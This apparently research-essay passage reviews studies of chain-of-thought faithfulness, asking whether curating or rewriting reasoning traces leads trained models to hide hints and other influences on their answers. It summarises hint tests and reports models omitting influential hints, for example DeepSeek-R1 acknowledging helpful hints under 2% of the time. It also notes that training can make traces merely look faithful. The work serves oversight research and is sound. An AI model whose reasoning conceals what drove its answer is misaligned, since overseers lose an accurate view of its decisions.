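Statement 1 is sometimes false. If the source model had settled on its answer before it began writing, its original trace was already unfaithful, and a rewriter could hardly make it less faithful. Even if statements 1 to 3 are all true, they show only that the edited trace no longer records what the source model did. The conclusion is about the trained model, which never saw the original words. It would follow only if the trained model wrote in the editor's style but computed its answers as the source model did, and supervised fine-tuning doesn't require that.

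Suppose a rewriter turns the shorthand "12÷3 → 4包, ×2 → 8" from the pens example into "I need four packs. At two dollars a pack, that comes to eight dollars." Suppose also that a model trained on such sentences writes "four packs" and then multiplies that four by two, so it answers "ten" if researchers change "four" to "five" in its trace. The trace is then faithful to the trained model, although the source model never wrote such sentences.

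Fine-tuning does not guarantee this result either. For a question *q*, a trace *c* made up of tokens *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, and an answer *a*, training reduces this loss:

$$-\sum_t \log p(c_t \mid q, c_{<t}) \; - \; \log p(a \mid q, c)$$

The last term is small whenever the model gives the right answer after the trace, whether it used the trace or worked out the answer directly from the question. A capable model may not need a trace to work out the price of twelve pens. On a hard competition problem, it probably can't find the answer without one, so training pushes it towards using the trace.

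That reliance can take time to develop. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) describes training transformers on worked traces for tasks such as sorting and comparison. Partway through training, the models often gave correct answers that contradicted their own traces. This mismatch disappeared late in training, and later still on harder tasks. A cold start is short (DeepSeek went through its few thousand examples two or three times), so a model might learn the new style without relying much on its trace. However, results on such narrow tasks may not carry over to a large base model, which already knows a lot of mathematics.

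The RL that follows can make a model rely more on its trace when the answer depends on it, because traces with sound intermediate results then earn more reward. But if the model can answer without the trace, rewarding the final answer gives it no incentive to use what it writes. Young cites *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025), which found that RL on outcomes made models somewhat more likely to disclose their use of hints, but that the improvement soon levelled off. Penalising particular content in the traces throughout RL would put more pressure on them than a one-off cleanup does, because the model could keep adjusting its wording to avoid the penalty.

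The simple argument holds in one kind of case, where a model copies a phrase that has no effect on its own reasoning. Anthropic's model may have done this when it learned from paraphrases to write "This is wrong" about a correct result. But a model could also copy such a phrase from an unedited trace, so this risk is a reason to check the training text, whoever wrote it.

### Rewriting that made traces more faithful

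Hase and Potts (2026) report in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that training on rewritten traces can improve faithfulness, which would mean that rewriting does not always damage it. They gave a model questions with two possible answers, once with a cue such as a professor's opinion and once without. A second model, the simulator, read the version with the cue, along with the trace and the answer, and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue.

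Hase and Potts counted a trace as unfaithful if the simulator's prediction was wrong. They then had the model rewrite its own trace to state that the cue had influenced it, and kept the new version only if it led the simulator to the right prediction. Training made the rewritten traces more probable and the unfaithful ones less probable.

They scored the result by combining two rates:

$$\sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers caught} \times \text{share of uninfluenced answers cleared}}$$

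A model that attributed every answer to the cue would score zero, because the simulator would never correctly identify an uninfluenced answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the score rose by about 35 percentage points. Rewriting was also five times as efficient as using RL alone. The improvement did not extend to cues against an answer rather than for one, so the model had not learned to disclose every kind of influence.

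Hase and Potts kept rewrites that helped predict the model's behaviour, and they trained the same model that had produced the behaviour. DeepSeek's readability curation aimed instead for a conversational style and a single language. The Hase and Potts experiment therefore shows that rewriting doesn't always make traces unfaithful, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's rewriting was harmless.

Adding an admission to the trace may not be enough. Hase and Potts compared their method with verbalization fine-tuning, an earlier method that also trains on traces rewritten to mention the cue. Verbalization fine-tuning raised the score by 5 points, compared with 27 for their method.

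### What the usual filters select for

The better argument against curation would apply even if developers rewrote nothing. They keep traces that reach the right answer and have an acceptable form, but neither property shows whether the source model used the text to reach its answer. They may also remove the most revealing passages, such as doubts, dead ends and admissions of guessing. A model trained on what remains could learn to produce respectable-looking reasoning whether or not it needs that reasoning to reach an answer.

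Correct answers do seem to be a poor guide to faithfulness. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare what each step of a trace should depend on with what it does depend on. For a step *Aᵢ*, they find a smallest set of earlier steps, *σᵢ*, from which it follows. They then measure how much the rest of the earlier text affects the step:

$$I(A_i;\, A_{<i} \setminus \sigma_i \mid q, \sigma_i)$$

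In the pens example, "four packs cost eight dollars" follows from "twelve pens make four packs" and the price in the question. If an earlier remark about the pens' colour also affected what the model wrote at that point, the quantity would be above zero. Liu and colleagues treat such dependence as unfaithful because the reasoning does not account for it.

On mathematics problems and questions that combine several facts, Liu and colleagues found only a weak or inconsistent relationship between this kind of unfaithfulness and correct answers. Keeping only correct traces would therefore do little to remove it. However, the measure takes the question as given, so it would not detect that a trace left out a professor's hint in the prompt.

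*Shape of Thought* (2025) reaches a similar view through training experiments. Models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters often learned more from model-written traces that ended in wrong answers than from correct traces written by people. The wrong traces frequently contained usable steps, and the study concludes that final-answer accuracy is "an unreliable proxy for CoT [chain-of-thought] faithfulness". But this evidence bears more on whether the steps are correct than on whether a model relied on them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates faithfulness from validity (whether the reasoning is sound), because a faithful trace can record a mistake.

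A correctness filter might even select more of the traces that the source model didn't need. It keeps more of the questions that the model usually gets right, and Du and colleagues found that reasoning tends to matter less on easy questions. Their restart tests on Qwen3 models counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the same final answer by more than ten percentage points. Almost every response to the difficult AIME problems contained at least one such step, while fewer responses did on school mathematics and MATH500.

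The same model can use its reasoning text in some cases and ignore it in others. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li and colleagues inserted flawed steps into Qwen3-4B's reasoning about whether requests to a music assistant were safe. They also tracked an internal signal associated with safety. When the flawed steps made the model's decisions worse, the signal stayed altered for many steps. Otherwise, the effect was small and soon faded, as if the model had ignored the inserted text. Both kinds of trace can end in the right decision, so a filter that checks only the decision would keep both. The Qwen team removed questions that an older model could answer without reasoning, which is a sensible partial remedy.

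Some evidence also supports the worry about deleting doubts. When Du and colleagues sorted steps by type, expressions of uncertainty were among the most likely to be consequential in correct responses by Qwen3-1.7B, whether or not the model was in its thinking mode. A rewriter who cut hesitations could therefore remove some consequential steps. But only about 2% of steps were consequential in the responses used to test whether judges could find them, so an editor could cut a good deal of text without removing one.

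### What a reader can and cannot catch

Defenders of readability curation can reply that an unreadable trace is useless for oversight, however faithful it is. Someone who doesn't know that "包" means "packs" can't check whether "4包" is the right amount. A reader can at least compare a readable trace with the question. If the prompt contains a professor's opinion that the trace never mentions, a careful reader can notice the omission and test whether removing the opinion changes the answer.

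Young's results show why access to readable traces matters. A keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but about 28.6% of the final answers, averaged over twelve open models in his hint tests. For OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, the figures were 89.6% and 1.3%. DeepSeek-R1 had a much smaller gap, with 95.5% and 72.5%.

A keyword search also counts traces that mention a hint only to dismiss it, so these rates overstate how often the models admitted being influenced. Even so, a user who read only the final answers would have missed most of the evidence. Making the summary readable but leaving the trace as it is, as Mistral largely did with Magistral, may therefore hide useful information from people who can't follow the trace.

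Reading the trace also has limits. Du and colleagues tested whether language models could pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked those steps above the others. They had to estimate each step's importance from a limited number of restarts, so even a perfect model would score only about 0.5 to 0.64.

The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about a ninth of that ceiling on problems from the same benchmarks as the training data. Judges fine-tuned for the task did better, but much more so on some responses than on others:

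| Responses | Fine-tuned judges | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ending in a wrong answer | 0.28–0.30 | 0.6 |
| Ending in a correct answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

A correctness filter keeps the responses in the bottom row, where it is hardest to tell from the wording which steps mattered. Du and colleagues suggest that part of the difference between correct and wrong responses may be an artefact, because wrong responses often contain an easily spotted decisive final step in which the model just announces its answer.

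The study's result bears only on the claim that a reader can tell from a clear trace which steps changed the outcome. Readers may still learn other things from a correct trace, and they can check its arithmetic. A step can also be logically necessary without changing the chance of a correct answer. If a model always works out that twelve pens make four packs, writing this down doesn't make a correct answer more likely, even though the model may use the number in the next line. The judges were also AI models, and most of the responses came from small models with thinking mode switched off.

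### Hint tests on DeepSeek-R1 and other open models

If curated training made models hide what influences them, DeepSeek-R1 should do badly on hint tests. The results vary so much that it is hard to say how well it does. Young cites Chen and colleagues as finding that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges 39% of the hints that changed its answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports 59%. Young's own tests give 74.8% or 94.8%, depending on how he classified the traces.

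Young thinks his rates are higher than Chen and colleagues' partly because his hints were more explicit. For instance, he told the model in plain English that an automated grader expected a certain letter, whereas Chen and colleagues put this in code. His judge may also have accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the model's host may have updated the model since the earlier test.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue in 59% of such cases, compared with only 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. R1 had been through the curated cold start, so the curation did not prevent a large improvement over a model without reasoning training. But the two models differ in far more than curated data. The study also presents evidence that training with reward models makes responses less faithful, which could explain some of the gap.

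Young tested several other models from families discussed earlier. Of the answers influenced by the hint, the table gives the percentage whose traces acknowledged it. For one column, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case. For the other, Young searched for set phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 |
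| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9 | 80.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | 66.5 |
| All twelve models | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The OLMo models change places between the two methods, and Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the phrase-and-panel method but seventh with Claude as the judge, although Young says the rankings are stable. The methods disagree too much for small differences between models to be evidence for or against a particular way of curating data. Young did not test DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which would have been the most informative comparison with DeepSeek-R1.

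His results do confirm that a model can write very readable traces and still leave out an important influence. GPT-OSS-120B, which had a near-perfect legibility score in tests by Emmons and colleagues, acknowledged 84.9% of influential hints overall, by Claude's count. But when the hint was that the model had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation, it acknowledged the influence only 16.7% of the time. Across all the models, that type of hint had the lowest acknowledgment rate (35.5%), and hints about stolen answer keys had the highest (79.4%).

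The acknowledgement rate also doesn't measure how often hints change a model's answer. Hints changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 41.2% of runs and MiniMax-M2.5's in 20.2%, although the two models had similar acknowledgement rates (74.8% and 73.1%). By Claude's calculation, the hint changed the answer with no acknowledgement in the trace in roughly 10% of DeepSeek-R1's hinted runs, compared with about 5% of MiniMax-M2.5's.

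Most of these tests push the model towards a wrong answer, but a correctness filter would discard a trace that followed a wrong hint. The shortcuts that survive the filter lead to right answers, and DeepSeek-R1 may disclose those much less often. *Examining the faithfulness of DeepSeek R1's chain-of-thought reasoning* (Young, Cornish and Rogers, 2025) tested the model on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. One would expect this pattern if training had favoured correct answers presented as independent work, but the model might also omit a helpful hint simply because it agrees with its reasoning.

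Ordinary mathematics and programming problems don't contain hints such as professors' opinions or leaked answers. The raw cold-start traces would therefore have contained few admissions of relying on such hints, and cleaning them up would have removed few. Hint tests might show no effect from the cleanup even if it had removed many admissions of guessing, which are the closest equivalent in this kind of data.

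A trace could also pass the hint test by acknowledging the cue, even if the rest of its reasoning had no effect on the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas with and without a cue. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, because the cue usually fixed the answer before the model began to reason.

### When training for faithfulness also improves readability

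The tests so far compare finished models. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training reward and measured the effect on faithfulness and readability. Their method, REMUL, rewards a model for writing reasoning that other models can continue to the same answer.

The researchers cut each trace a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through and gave the openings to three listener models. The model that wrote the trace earned a point each time a listener reached the same answer it had, right or wrong, up to nine points per trace. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on correct final answers without training it on the text of the reasoning. They also trained versions with only one kind of reward.

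The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of reasoning problems. Hint use is the percentage of changed answers that the model attributed to the hint. The truncation and mistakes columns measure, from 0 to 1, how much the model's accuracy depended on the text of its trace when the researchers cut the trace short or inserted errors. An AI model rated legibility out of 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Hint use | Truncation | Mistakes | Legibility |
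|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 93.2 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 94.7 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 91.1 |
| Hint use only | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.39 | 0.67 | – |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 94.1 |

Training for listener agreement raised all three measures of faithfulness and made the traces slightly easier to read. Training for correct answers alone lowered all three, along with readability. This is evidence against a general trade-off between readable and faithful reasoning, and it suggests that the RL after a cold start may weaken faithfulness more than the cold start itself does.

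The changes are modest, and differences in accuracy could explain part of the pattern. The truncation measure uses accuracy at each cut, so a model that gets more questions wrong may appear to depend more on its trace. Accuracy can't explain the whole pattern, because REMUL improved both accuracy and the truncation score, while training for hint use lowered both.

Training for hint use can also teach a model to look more faithful than it is. The trained model mentioned hints much more often, but its answers depended less on its reasoning than before. Sivakumaran and colleagues counted only whether the model cited the hint when its answer had changed, so it wasn't penalized for citing hints indiscriminately. Hase and Potts's score guards against that, but it doesn't measure how much the answer depends on the rest of the trace.

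REMUL also suggests that fewer second thoughts need not mean less faithful reasoning. After the training, Qwen3-14B used fewer expressions such as "wait" and "hold on" on all four problem sets. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the average fell from 4.37 to 3.70 per trace, while dependence on the text increased on both tests. But the training changed how the model reasoned, whereas an editor who deletes "wait" from a finished trace changes only the record of the source model's reasoning.

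The results are less relevant to readability curation than they might seem. Listener agreement rewards text that contains enough reasoning for another model to reach the same answer, which is close to what Roytburg and colleagues measured when they tested how useful traces were to small models. Filtering by language or changing pronouns doesn't test whether a trace contains that reasoning.

### Training on structured traces

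*ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a cold start designed for readability affects faithfulness. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on traces with a fixed structure, in which the model restates the problem, lists the facts, makes a plan, works through it, gives the answer and rates its own confidence. Qwen3-8B wrote these sections one at a time for 10,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers kept the roughly 8,000 traces with correct answers.

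They then used RL on 2,000 problems, with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right structure, references to the earlier sections and well-judged confidence. For comparison, they trained "Plain" models with the same amount of data, but used ordinary traces and rewarded only correct answers in RL.

QwQ-32B, used as a judge, usually rated the structured traces as easier to follow. In a hint test, the researchers told each model that a professor had indicated the correct answer, and measured how often the model acknowledged the hint when the hint changed its answer from wrong to right. These are the averages over four test sets, in per cent.

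| Model size | Structured | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 79 | 65 |
| 4 billion | 94 | 66 |
| 8 billion | 93 | 79 |

The structured models acknowledged the hint more often on every test set and at every model size. Accuracy was broadly similar, with the largest gap on AIME 2024. A cold start that makes traces easier to read can therefore be part of a training recipe that also makes models more likely to acknowledge hints.

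The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the cold-start traces, because the RL rewards also differed. The structure also makes disclosure easier, since a model that has to list every fact it was given will tend to list the professor's hint whether or not it uses it. However, Sun and colleagues report that corrupting the opening sections sharply reduced accuracy, which suggests that the models used those sections.

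In their other test of faithfulness, QwQ-32B judged whether the reasoning followed the model's own facts and plan. It did in about 90% or more of traces, both before and after RL. The reward for cross-references had a much larger effect on how often the reasoning mentioned earlier sections by name. Before RL, it mentioned each one in between 7% and 66% of traces, depending on the model, the section and the test. Afterwards, it did so in more than 80%.

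Like the Qwen team's check on summaries, this second test only compares parts of the text with each other, so it would not detect a model that picked its answer first and then wrote the facts, plan and reasoning to match.

How the researchers produced the traces may also matter. Qwen3-8B wrote the facts and plan before the main reasoning, so it could use them as it worked. DeepSeek's rewriter started from reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Zero had already finished, so any opening it added could not have influenced that reasoning, though a model trained on the result might learn to use such openings. *ReFIne* is therefore better evidence for asking a source model to write clearly from the start than for tidying its traces afterwards.

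### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of raw and curated cold-start data that measures faithfulness. Anthropic's paraphrasing experiment has a suitable control for rewriting but measures accuracy instead. *ReFIne* measures faithfulness but changes the RL as well as the data. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 differ in almost every stage of training, so even a full set of hint and perturbation tests on both couldn't isolate the effect of the cleanup.

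The experiment proposed earlier for accuracy, which trains copies of a base model on raw, filtered and rewritten versions of the same traces, would need two additions to test faithfulness. Researchers would have to run perturbation tests before and after RL, since RL could make a model depend on text it had at first only imitated. They would also have to include some questions with planted hints in the cold-start data, along with traces in which the source model admitted using the hints. Otherwise, the cleanup would have hardly any admissions to remove, and a hint test on the finished models would show little about whether removing them matters.
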